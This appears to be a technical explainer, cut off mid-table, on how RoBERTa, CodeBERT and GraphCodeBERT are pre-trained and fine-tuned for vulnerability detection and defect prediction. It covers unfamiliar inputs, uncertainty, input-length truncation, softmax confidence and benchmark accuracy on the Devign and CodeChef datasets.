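# CodeBERT, RoBERTa and GraphCodeBERT for Defect Prediction and Vulnerability Detection: Accuracy and Reliability on Unfamiliar Code

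## The two tasks, and what it means for code to be unfamiliar

RoBERTa, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are neural networks that convert text or source code into vectors, lists of numbers that a simple classifier can work with. Researchers fine-tune these already trained networks by training them a little further on labelled examples of one task, then use them to label new code. Two tasks are common in research on these models. Vulnerability detection labels a piece of code as containing a security flaw or not, and defect prediction labels it as faulty or not, sometimes with the type of fault. In both tasks, the model works from the source text and never runs the code.

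The models' labels are often wrong, so a second line of research looks for a signal that identifies doubtful labels for a person to check. Much of that work is based on the only partly correct idea that a model fails on code unlike its training code. Most of this section explains why the idea is only partly correct.

### What the classifier receives and returns

The classifier's input is usually the source text of a single function, without any of the code that calls it. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed five years of papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection and found that nine in ten define the task this way. The classifier returns a probability for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

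A static analyser also examines source code without running it, but it applies rules that its developers wrote by hand. One rule might raise a warning when code uses a pointer after freeing its memory. The warning identifies the line and the rule, so a programmer can check both. A fine-tuned classifier relies only on patterns that linked text to label in its training examples, and it normally gives no reason for its answer.

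A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A failed test demonstrates a fault, but a passed test does not rule out faults on other inputs. A classifier's label is a quick guess that cannot by itself show whether the code has a fault. It is useful mainly for deciding which function a reviewer should open first.

A fault can be as small as one missing character. *Convolutional Neural Networks over Control Flow Graphs for Software Defect Prediction* (Phan, Nguyen and Bui, 2018) gives two C functions meant to add up the integers from 1 to N. One advances its counter with `i+=1`, while the other has `i=1` and so loops forever. A tool that computes traditional code metrics, such as the number of lines, gave both functions identical scores. Running the faulty function exposes the problem at once, but a classifier has to detect it from the missing `+`.

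### Three meanings of "defect prediction"

The most relevant studies of CodeBERT and related models use "defect prediction" to mean predicting faults in a submitted program. The programs come from CodeChef, a programming contest site that runs each submission and records a verdict. *CodeImprove* (Rathnasuriya, Zhao and Yang, 2025) describes a set of 33,822 C and C++ submissions with four labels: no defect (11,362), wrong output (13,656), timeout error (5,101) and runtime error (3,703). The classifier uses only the program's text to predict what happened when the site ran it.

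Elsewhere the term usually refers to the history of a software project. Bludau and Pretschner (2022), in *Feature Sets in Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, explain that defect prediction traditionally covers every module or release of a system, while just-in-time defect prediction classifies new changes. A team can use a prediction about a file or release to decide where to spend its testing time. Predictions about a commit, which is one recorded change to the project, arrive while the author still remembers it.

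Commit labels also come from a different source. Researchers commonly derive them with the SZZ algorithm, which starts from a commit that fixed a bug and traces back to the change that probably introduced it. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a defect that can't be seen from the commit alone. The commit moves the file `Config.java` from one package to another without changing its contents. Another file, which the commit does not touch, still imports the class from its old location, so the project no longer compiles.

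Some commit-level systems also use CodeBERT, so unrelated results can share both a model name and a task name. For example, a score for detecting failed contest programs is not evidence of how well a model identifies risky commits.

Scores on the "defect detection" task in CodeXGLUE, a widely used collection of benchmarks for code models, measure vulnerability detection, despite the task's name. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as finding defects that an attacker could use, such as resource leaks or use-after-free errors. The task uses the Devign dataset, which contains 27,318 vulnerable and non-vulnerable C functions extracted from security-related commits in the open-source projects QEMU and FFmpeg.

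### Counting right and wrong answers

Four measures of a classifier's performance can be calculated from one table of counts. The counts below are for CodeBERT on the 2,732 Devign functions held back for testing. They are the whole numbers that reproduce the accuracy, precision and recall that Rathnasuriya and colleagues published.

| Dataset label | CodeBERT: vulnerable | CodeBERT: clean | Total |
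|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 600 | 655 | 1,255 |
| Clean | 363 | 1,114 | 1,477 |
| Total | 963 | 1,769 | 2,732 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the dataset's labels, (600 + 1,114) / 2,732, or 62.7%. Precision is the share of flagged functions that are labelled vulnerable, 600 / 963, or 62.3%. Recall is the share of functions labelled vulnerable that the model flags, 600 / 1,255, or 47.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), or 54.1%. It is low if either precision or recall is low.

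Accuracy alone can make a model look better than it is. A program that labeled every one of these functions "clean" would be 54.1% accurate and find no vulnerabilities.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues list 14,858 of the Devign functions as vulnerable and 12,460 as clean, but the two counts are probably swapped. In the table, 1,255 of 2,732 functions are vulnerable, which is 46%, and 12,460 is also 46% of the whole set.

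With more than two labels, precision and recall need averaging over the classes, and the result depends on the method. If each class is weighted by its size, average recall always equals accuracy, because the class sizes cancel and leave the number of correct answers divided by the number of inputs. This is why CodeBERT's accuracy and recall on the CodeChef programs are both 81.98%. Some papers average this way for two labels as well. *Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) reports a recall of 63.4% for CodeBERT on Devign, far above the 47.8% in the table, but its accuracy differs from the table's by less than a point. Most of the difference in recall probably comes from the averaging method.

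### Out-of-distribution and out-of-scope

If a team fine-tunes CodeBERT on contest programs and then applies it to router firmware, the firmware is out-of-distribution because it comes from a source that the training data did not represent. An input is out-of-scope if the model gets it wrong, regardless of its source.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put the difference in symbols. Let f(x) be the model's answer for an input x, and Ω(x) the true label. The scope of the model is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

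D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The in-distribution set, D_ID, contains the inputs that share the distribution of the training data, so it depends only on the task and the data. The model's scope, D_f, depends on the model, and a second network with different weights will probably have a different scope. The two sets are defined independently, so an input can lie in both, in one, or in neither.

The meaning of "out-of-scope" varies slightly between papers. Guérin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" to mean actual errors. Rathnasuriya and colleagues use "out-of-scope" more loosely, for any input the model is prone to mishandle, even if it gets that input right by luck. In their experiments, they use mispredictions as a proxy for out-of-scope inputs and acknowledge that this estimate can be rough.

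Here are the four combinations for a CodeBERT classifier with the four CodeChef labels. The program that searches for a minimum is a real case from Rathnasuriya and colleagues, shown in its original and rewritten forms. The other two programs are invented.

| Combination | Program | True label | CodeBERT's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, in-scope | Contest entry that adds the integers from 1 to N, with `i += 1` in its loop | No defect | No defect |
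| In-distribution, out-of-scope | Contest entry that finds the smallest of n numbers, then runs `c = c * min` n − 1 times | Wrong output | No defect |
| Out-of-distribution, in-scope | The minimum program after a tool has rewritten it, with `n > i` in place of `i < n` | Wrong output | Wrong output |
| Out-of-distribution, out-of-scope | `int main() { printf("hi") }`, which lacks a semicolon | Syntax error | Any of the four, all wrong |

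The original minimum program shows how a classifier can fail on ordinary-looking code. It appears to be an attempt at MNMX, a CodeChef problem that Phan and colleagues describe. The task is to shrink an array to one element by repeatedly picking two neighbours and deleting the larger. Each deletion adds the smaller value to a total, which must be kept as low as possible. The lowest possible total is the array's minimum multiplied by n − 1, but the program raises the minimum to the power n − 1. If that reading is right, nothing in the C code looks out of place, and the fault can be found only by comparing the code with the problem statement, which the classifier never receives.

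The model fails on the program with the missing semicolon because the program's true label is not one it can assign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calls the appearance of such a new class semantic shift. Covariate shift changes the form of the input but preserves its label, as the rewriting tool did. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines the distinction formally for code, treating each input as a pair of comment and code. A shift may change the distribution of these pairs alone, or the distribution of the labels as well.

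The rewritten program is out-of-distribution by origin, because no contestant wrote it, but the changes are slight. Someone could dispute that classification, and nobody has a sharp test for membership in D_ID to settle it. Guérin and colleagues show the difficulty with photographs that they brighten in steps. A network's accuracy falls from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and where to draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar images is a matter of choice. It is much easier to check whether a prediction matches its label, at least on data that already have labels.

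Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, add a third notion, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which engineers declare that a system is meant to work. For example, a team might declare that its classifier is for C functions only. A Java class would then be outside the domain even if the model happened to label it correctly.

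How good a guide to error is unfamiliarity, then? For code it depends heavily on the kind. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, trained models to recognise which contest problem a program solves, a different task from the two above but one with similar inputs. They then tested the models on programs that differed from the training set in one chosen respect. For a small convolutional network on Python programs the results were these:

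| What was new in the test programs | Accuracy on familiar programs | Accuracy on unfamiliar programs |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| The date (later submissions) | 97.5% | 92.6% |
| The syntax trees (unusual structure) | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| The tokens (unusual names and symbols) | 97.5% | 61.0% |

Accuracy barely changed on code by new authors, but unusual vocabulary reduced it by more than a third. A fifth kind of shift used programs for problems outside the label list, so accuracy was necessarily zero.

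The same experiments show that scope depends on the model. On a larger Python set with unusual tokens, the convolutional network and a simpler one scored below 54%, while RoBERTa, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT all stayed above 88%. The test programs were equally far from the fine-tuning data for every model, but many more of them were within the pre-trained models' scope.

Errors on familiar inputs are more dangerous than correct predictions on unfamiliar ones, because a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs will let those errors through. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, one that rejects every out-of-distribution input and accepts every other, and tested it on 27 image datasets with two networks. Even in the most favourable case, where all the out-of-distribution images belonged to new classes, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's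 errors. With altered images it missed more, and it also rejected many correct predictions. The proportions may differ for code, but the argument still applies, because a model can fail even on its own training set, which is clearly in-distribution. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set the threshold of such monitors, makes the same point about training data and judges a monitor only by whether it rejects wrong predictions.

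### Two sources of uncertainty

A model's predictions can also be uncertain for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data themselves, while epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, whereas no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

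A C function whose whole body is `strcpy(dst, src)` copies a string without checking its length. If every caller passes a short string, the function does no harm. If one caller passes a string from the network, an attacker can overwrite memory. Two projects could contain this same function, labeled "vulnerable" in one and "clean" in the other, so a classifier that receives only the function can at best estimate the probability that it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues found that in almost all cases nobody can decide whether a function is vulnerable without further context.

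Epistemic uncertainty arises when, for example, a function calls a project's private memory allocator that never appears in the training data. Anyone familiar with the allocator may easily see whether the function is safe. More labelled examples that use the allocator would help the model, whereas more copies of the `strcpy` function would only confirm that its label varies.

Whether uncertainty is reducible depends partly on what the classifier receives as input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that what counts as reducible depends on what counts as knowledge. If the classifier received a function's callers as well as the function itself, it could learn to resolve much of the ambiguity about `strcpy`.

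Both kinds of doubt are distinct from being out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues observe that a classifier's probabilities express doubt about which known label to choose, which is separate from where the input came from. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats. A code model can likewise label a function from an unfamiliar project with high confidence, and its confidence can be appropriately low for a kind of `strcpy` wrapper that appeared often in its training data.

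## How the three models are pre-trained and fine-tuned

RoBERTa, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are versions of one transformer with increasingly specialised training. A transformer turns a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) into one vector per token by repeatedly mixing information between positions. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa on English text. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) created CodeBERT by training RoBERTa further on code and its documentation. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) created GraphCodeBERT by starting from CodeBERT's weights and adding a graph of how values pass between variables. All of this is pre-training, which needs no human labels. The figures below are for the base size, with about 125 million parameters.

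| | RoBERTa | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | RoBERTa's | CodeBERT's |
| Training material | 160 GB of English text | 2.1 million functions with documentation, plus functions alone | 2.3 million functions with documentation |
| What the model predicts | Hidden tokens | Hidden tokens; which tokens are replacements | Hidden tokens; graph edges; links between graph and code |
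| Training steps | 500,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Sequences per step | About 8,000 | 2,048 | 1,024 |

The following invented C function shows what happens at each stage:

```c
int read_sample(int *buf, int len, int i) {
    int v = buf[i];
    return v;
}
```

The function returns element `i` of an array without checking that `i` lies between 0 and `len - 1`. If a caller passes a larger number, the function reads memory beyond the end of the array. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug of this kind in the operating system SerenityOS, whose code for reading ZIP files did not check the lengths of the file name and an extra field, so it could also read out of bounds.

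### RoBERTa: predicting hidden tokens in English text

RoBERTa's tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into several pieces. The name `read_sample` becomes `read`, `_` and `sample`, and the whole function comes to roughly thirty pieces. Because the vocabulary is built from bytes, the tokeniser can encode any input, including C, without an "unknown" token.

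Each piece has its own vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector for the piece's position. The table of piece vectors holds about 38 million numbers, nearly a third of the model's parameters.

The vectors then pass through twelve layers, whose central operation is attention. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a shorter vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the token's new vector is the weighted sum of all the values. In matrix form:

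head = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key, here 64. M is a mask, with 0 for pairs of tokens that may exchange information and −∞ for pairs that may not. In RoBERTa, every token can attend to every other, so the vector for `v` in the example's `return v` can take in information from `buf[i]` on the line above. Each layer runs twelve such heads in parallel, then passes every vector through a small feed-forward network.

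The model is trained to fill in gaps in text. The procedure selects 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a mask marker and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model predicts the original token at each selected position, with a loss of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. Liu and colleagues drew a new random selection each time they fed a text to the model. They also dropped the second task used to train the earlier model BERT, which was to predict whether two passages followed each other.

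RoBERTa's pre-training text came from books and Wikipedia (16 GB), 63 million news articles (76 GB), web pages linked from Reddit (38 GB) and story-like web text (31 GB). Any source code in this text was incidental, so when researchers fine-tune RoBERTa to find vulnerabilities, nearly everything it learns about programming comes from the labelled examples.

### CodeBERT: code with its documentation

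CodeBERT has the same architecture as RoBERTa. Its training data come from a corpus that Husain, Wu and colleagues collected for *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (2019) from public GitHub projects in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby. They took only projects that at least one other project uses, and removed near-duplicates, functions shorter than three lines and functions with "test" in their names. For documented functions, they kept the first paragraph of the documentation.

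Feng and colleagues report 2,137,293 functions with documentation and 6,452,446 without. The second figure is identical to Husain and colleagues' total for all functions, documented or not, so the two should not be added together. Only about 4.1 million of the 6,452,446 functions have no documentation.

CodeBERT's first task is RoBERTa's gap-filling task, applied to a function and its description together. If the word "maximum" is missing from the description, the code may supply it, and the other way round. The second task, replaced-token detection, can also use code that has no description. Two simple statistical models, one for English and one for code, propose plausible substitutes for some tokens. CodeBERT must then decide, for every token, whether it is original. In `read_sample`, a substitute might turn `buf[i]` into `buf[v]`. The loss is

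L = −Σ [δᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − δᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the probability CodeBERT gives to token i being original, and δᵢ is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign and has 1 − log pᵢ in place of log(1 − pᵢ), presumably by mistake.)

Replaced-token detection resembles finding faults, since a wrong variable or operator is a common kind of bug, although the substitutes come from word statistics rather than programmers' mistakes. The task seems to have added little. Feng and colleagues measured its effect on code search, where a model ranks functions by how well they match a description. The score is the average of one divided by the correct function's rank. Gap-filling alone gave 0.755, and both tasks together gave 0.760. The starting weights mattered more. Gap-filling from random weights gave 0.700, about the same as RoBERTa without pre-training on code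 (0.697).

Feng and colleagues also tested the gap-filling version without fine-tuning. They hid the word `max` or `min` in a function and asked the model to choose the right one, given the description and the rest of the code. CodeBERT was right 85.7% of the time and RoBERTa 62.5%. When the models received the description but only the code before the gap, CodeBERT's accuracy fell to 59.1%, not far above guessing. CodeBERT had learned a good deal about which words belong together in code and documentation, but that is much easier than learning to check whether an index can exceed an array's length.

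### GraphCodeBERT: where each value comes from

GraphCodeBERT receives the code and a data-flow graph. To build the graph, a parser finds every occurrence of a variable and makes it a node. An edge from one node to another means that the second gets its value from the first. For an assignment `x = expr`, each variable in `expr` has an edge to `x`. Applied to `read_sample`, the rule gives seven nodes and five edges:

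| From | To |
|---|---|
| Parameter `buf` | `buf` in `buf[i]` |
| Parameter `i` | `i` in `buf[i]` |
| `buf` in `buf[i]` | `v` in `int v` |
| `i` in `buf[i]` | `v` in `int v` |
| `v` in `int v` | `v` in `return v` |

The seventh node, the parameter `len`, has no edges because the function never uses it, which is a useful clue in such a small function. A programmer could fix the bug by adding `if (i < 0 || i >= len) return -1;` before the read. The graph would then gain an edge from the parameter `len` to its use in the check, but none from the check to `buf[i]`, because a comparison passes no value to the read. It would therefore show that the function uses `len`, but not that the check protects the array. Calls can also move data without an assignment. For example, `memcpy(dst, src, n)` copies bytes from `src` to `dst`, but the assignment rule adds no edge between them.

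The nodes follow the code tokens in the model's input, and the mask M controls what each token or node can attend to. A node can attend to itself, to the nodes that supply its value and to the code token it stands for. The node for `v` in `int v` can therefore attend to the nodes for `buf` and `i` but not to the one for `len`. Code and documentation tokens can all attend to one another, as before, and the marker at the start of the input can attend to everything.

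GraphCodeBERT adds two pre-training tasks to masked language modeling. In edge prediction, the edges of 20% of the nodes in the data flow graph are hidden, and the model predicts which pairs of nodes were connected. In node alignment, the links between 20% of the nodes and their code tokens are hidden, and the model predicts those links. For both tasks, the model computes the probability of a connection from the dot product of the two vectors.

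In Guo and colleagues' tests, removing the data-flow graph lowered GraphCodeBERT's code-search score from 0.713 to 0.693, the same as CodeBERT's. They also give an example in which the model estimates the probability that the description "Return sum value of an array" matches a Python function. When they changed the function to return the mean, the estimate was still 0.86 without data flow, but 0.46 with it, just on the correct side of 0.5. This is a single example, which they chose to illustrate the benefit of the graph.

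### No C or C++ among the six languages

The pre-training corpus contains neither C nor C++, the languages of Devign and the CodeChef programs. CodeBERT's pre-training therefore included no systematic exposure to pointer arithmetic, `malloc` and `free`, or the C preprocessor. GraphCodeBERT also needs data-flow rules for C before it can use its graph. Contest programs differ from the corpus in more than language, because the corpus consists of code that other projects depend on.

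Some knowledge carries over because C shares braces, loops, operators and many names with Java, Go and PHP. Feng and colleagues tested CodeBERT on describing snippets of C#, another language missing from its pre-training. It scored 22.4 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference descriptions, against RoBERTa's 19.8. C# is close to Java, however, and describing code does not require tracking memory. *CodeNet* (2021) reports transfer from C to other languages. It tested C-BERT, an encoder pre-trained on 10,000 popular C projects, on classifying programs in several languages, and C-BERT did best on Java and Python.

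For vulnerability detection, pre-training on the right language seems to help. *DiverseVul* (2023), a study of a large vulnerability dataset, found that code-specific pre-training tasks on C and C++ made a big difference and mattered more than model size.

The amount of labelled data matters too. Le, Babar and Thai (2024), in *Software Vulnerability Prediction in Low-Resource Languages*, fine-tuned CodeBERT on Kotlin, Swift and Rust and got F1 scores of around 0.35, compared with about 0.9 in earlier work on C and C++. They describe CodeBERT as "originally trained" on C and C++. The pre-training corpus contained none of the five languages, so this must refer to fine-tuning, and the corpus cannot easily explain the gap. A likelier reason is that the datasets for the three newer languages had only 20, 36 and 90 vulnerable functions, although they also differed in other ways.

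In studies of CodeBERT on C, "familiar" code usually means code that resembles the fine-tuning examples, because CodeBERT was not pre-trained on C.

### Fine-tuning: from a vector to a label

Fine-tuning works in almost the same way for all three models. The tokeniser puts a special marker at the start of the input, and the marker's vector passes through the layers with the others. Since it can attend to every token, its final version serves as a summary of the whole function. A small new classification layer turns those 768 numbers into one score per label. Softmax then converts the scores z into probabilities:

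pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the scores for `read_sample` are 0.9 for "vulnerable" and −0.3 for "clean". Since exp(0.9) is 2.46 and exp(−0.3) is 0.74, the probability of "vulnerable" is 2.46 / 3.20, or 0.77. The classifier therefore predicts "vulnerable" with 77% confidence. Some programs compute a single score for two-label tasks and apply a sigmoid function, which gives the same result as softmax on two scores whose difference equals that score.

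Training compares this probability with the dataset's label, using cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(correct label)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.26 if the label is "vulnerable" and 1.46 if it is "clean". An optimiser averages the loss over a batch of functions and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, including those from pre-training. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Published settings are similar across tasks:

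| Source | Model and task | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | RoBERTa, English sentence tasks | 0.00001–0.00003 | 16 or 32 | 10 |
| Feng and colleagues | CodeBERT, code search | 0.00001 | 64 | Up to 8 |
| Guo and colleagues | GraphCodeBERT, finding functions that do the same thing | 0.00002 | 16 | Early stopping |
| *CodeNet* | C-BERT, classifying programs | 0.00002 | 32 | 5 |
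| Le and colleagues | CodeBERT, vulnerability detection | 0.00001 | Not given | Up to 10 |

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. These rates are at least ten times smaller than the models' peak pre-training rates, so that a few thousand examples do not erase what the model has learned. Early stopping ends training when the score on a separate validation set stops improving.

Fine-tuning is also much shorter than pre-training. Rathnasuriya and Yang used 21,854 training functions from Devign and 21,647 from CodeChef. With a batch size of 32, ten epochs on Devign take about 6,800 steps, while CodeBERT's pre-training took 100,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each.

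### What the length limit cuts off

The models accept at most 512 tokens, including two special markers, which leaves 510 for code. Fine-tuning scripts commonly set the limit between 400 and 512 tokens and drop any code beyond it. GraphCodeBERT also accepts up to 128 graph nodes, but these do not raise the limit on code.

How many functions this affects depends on the dataset. *Pre-training by Predicting Program Dependencies for Vulnerability Analysis Tasks* (2024) reports that over 83% of the C and C++ functions in its open-source test set fit within 512 tokens. In PrimeVul, a larger vulnerability dataset, Bian and colleagues found that at least a fifth of functions exceed 660 tokens. The share of functions over 512 tokens may be higher still in Devign. *Multi-View Pre-Trained Model for Code Vulnerability Identification* (2022) used functions from Devign's two source projects, FFmpeg and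 QEMU, and had 18,519 left after discarding those over 512 tokens. If it started from Devign's 27,318, about a third were too long. Discarding long functions avoids the problem in the experiment, but the score then applies only to shorter ones.

Truncation affects vulnerable functions most, because they tend to be long. In PrimeVul's training set, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Bian and colleagues also located the lines that programmers changed to fix each vulnerability. In vulnerable functions of over 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes lay entirely beyond the cutoff. *VulnScout-C* (2026) gives the example of a `free()` that comes more than 512 tokens after its `malloc()`, in which case the model cannot receive both.

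Truncation also damages the training data, because a function keeps its "vulnerable" label even when the flawed lines are cut. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) treats this as a hidden labelling error. The problem is worst when a dataset contains a function both before and after its fix, and the fix lies past the cutoff. The two inputs are then identical but have opposite labels, so the model cannot learn to tell them apart, and it minimizes its loss on the pair by giving each label a probability of 0.5.

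There are several ways around the input limit. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* keeps only the lines most relevant to a vulnerability. Bian and colleagues split a function into overlapping windows of up to 128 tokens, put the function's signature before each one, and combine the resulting vectors in a weighted sum. Another option is a model that accepts longer input. In *Data and Context Matter* (2025), doubling the limit of a similar encoder, UniXcoder, from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised its F1 from 84.7% to 94.2%. But CodeBERT reached 91% in the same study with 512 tokens, so input length was not the only factor.

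### Why the output layer cannot answer "I do not know"

Softmax divides a total probability of one among the known labels, so the highest probability is never below 0.5 with two labels, or below 0.25 with the four CodeChef labels. The model assigns one of those four labels even to the program with the missing semicolon. An even split is the most uncertain output possible, but it means that the known labels look equally likely, not that none of them fits.

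Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Adding the same number to every zₖ multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. Scores of 5 and 5 therefore give the same probabilities as −5 and −5, even if the first pair reflected strong evidence for both labels and the second reflected no evidence for either.

The training loss then pushes probabilities towards the extremes. With two labels, the loss depends only on the gap between the correct label's score and the other score:

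| Gap in favour of the correct label | Probability of the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

As the gap grows, the loss keeps falling but never reaches zero, so the model can still reduce it by becoming more confident on training examples it already classifies correctly.

Cross-entropy does not always reward certainty. Suppose the training set contains ten identical copies of the `strcpy` wrapper, seven of them labelled "vulnerable". The average loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 0.7, which matches its frequency. But real functions seldom repeat exactly. If the ten wrappers have different variable names, a network with 125 million parameters can learn to tell them apart and predict each one's label with near certainty. Early stopping limits this, but the training loss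 keeps falling as the predictions get closer to the labels.

None of these steps trains the output layer to detect unfamiliar code. With two labels, the gap between the scores shows which side of a boundary the function's vector is on and how far it is from that boundary, but not whether any training example was nearby. In practice, according to Rathnasuriya and Yang, a model may confidently label a vulnerable function "clean" because it resembles clean functions on the surface. Temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant after training, can make the probabilities less extreme, but they still add up to one. A team could add a third label for "neither", but the model would need training examples of it, and no collection could cover every kind of code the model might be given.

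## Accuracy on standard benchmarks

Researchers usually test these encoders on a random split of a labelled dataset, fine-tuning them on most of it and scoring them on the rest. In 2026, the three encoders labelled 62–64% of the test functions correctly on Devign and 82–85% of the programs on CodeChef. On a third dataset, Big-Vul, CodeBERT has reached an F1 of 0.91. These scores differ far more between datasets than between models, and much of that difference comes from how the datasets were built.

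### How Devign got its labels

Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, collected commits from four large C projects and released the functions from two of them, the machine emulator QEMU and the video toolkit FFmpeg. They kept only commits whose messages contain a security-related word, such as "DoS" or "injection". Four professional security researchers then decided whether each commit fixed a vulnerability. Zhou and colleagues took the pre-commit version of each function that a commit changed, and labelled it "vulnerable" if the commit fixed a vulnerability and "clean" otherwise.

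The researchers spent 600 hours on 48,687 commits. That is about 44 seconds per commit, including a second round to cross-check the labels. They also judged commits, not functions. If a fix changed five functions, all five became "vulnerable", even if four of them only needed a new argument. (The next section covers label errors and duplicates.)

The clean functions in Devign are unusual too, because each comes from a commit with a security-related word in its message. A classifier tested on Devign therefore has to separate code that programmers changed to fix a vulnerability from code they changed for other, often related, reasons. This is probably harder than finding vulnerable functions in a whole project.

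The original paper also supports the earlier conclusion that 14,858 is the number of clean functions, not vulnerable ones. It lists 10,068 vulnerable and 12,293 clean functions for QEMU and FFmpeg, and the public dataset contains 4,957 more functions. If 14,858 functions were vulnerable, 97% of the additional functions would have to be vulnerable, which is unlikely. A model that always answers "clean" would therefore be right 54.4% of the time on the whole dataset.

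### Seven years of scores on Devign

Zhou and colleagues did not publish an official split for the two projects, so for CodeXGLUE, Lu and colleagues shuffled the functions and used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The table compares their 2021 accuracies with three later sets. The 2023 scores come from *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, the 2025 score from *CodeImprove*, and the 2026 scores from Rathnasuriya and Yang. All four studies used 2,732 test functions.

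| Classifier | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 59.4% | – | – | – |
| TextCNN | 60.7% | – | – | – |
| RoBERTa | 61.1% | – | – | 62.0% |
| CodeBERT | 62.1% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| GraphCodeBERT | – | 63.7% | – | 64.3% |

BiLSTM and TextCNN are older networks. A BiLSTM processes tokens one after another in both directions, while TextCNN is a convolutional model that detects short runs of neighbouring tokens. In 2021 CodeBERT classified 38 more of the 2,732 functions correctly than TextCNN did, a lead of 1.4 percentage points, and RoBERTa classified 10 more than TextCNN. Lu and colleagues called the improvement limited and suggested adding information about code structure, such as syntax trees or data flow.

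GraphCodeBERT already uses data flow, so its scores are a rough test of that suggestion. It was 27 functions ahead of CodeBERT in 2026 and three behind in 2023. Neither gap means much. With 2,732 test functions, the 95% margin of error on a score near 63% is

1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 2,732) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points either way. A comparison of two models on the same functions can be more precise than this, but fine-tuning also varies between studies, and CodeBERT's own four scores span 1.7 points. The evidence that RoBERTa is slightly worse than CodeBERT is a little better, since it came second in both studies that tested the two together. Rathnasuriya and Yang also tested four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, all of which scored below CodeBERT.

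In 2019, Zhou and colleagues reported higher accuracy for their own graph network, 74.3% on QEMU and 69.6% on FFmpeg. Those figures are not comparable with the ones in the table because the team trained and tested a separate model for each project and left out the largest 15% of functions. They also describe the held-out quarter of the data as validation data, so they may have used the same functions to decide when to stop training and to measure accuracy.

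### CodeChef: many attempts at a few problems

The 2026 accuracies on CodeChef were 82.2% for RoBERTa, 84.4% for CodeBERT and 85.4% for GraphCodeBERT. The 2023 study found the opposite order for CodeBERT (84.4%) and GraphCodeBERT (84.0%), as it did on Devign.

Wrong output, the most common of the four outcomes, accounts for 40.4% of the 33,822 programs. CodeBERT therefore avoids about three quarters of the errors that would come from always predicting the most common outcome, compared with a fifth on Devign. It is odd that the same model does so much better here, even though it isn't given the problem statement.

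The likely explanation is that the dataset is very narrow. Phan and colleagues, who created the original version, took every C and C++ submission to just four contest problems. *Precise Learning of Source Code Contextual Semantics via Hierarchical Dependence Structure* (2021), which used their data, lists the same four. Phan and colleagues divided each problem's submissions at random in the ratio 3:1:1, so the test programs attempt the same problems as the training programs. They trained a separate classifier for each problem:

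| Problem | Submissions | Always the most common outcome | Symbol counts | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOW016: greatest common divisor and least common multiple | 10,648 | 39.1% | 60.0% | 75.5% |
| MNMX: cheapest way to shrink an array | 8,745 | 59.0% | 77.5% | 84.1% |
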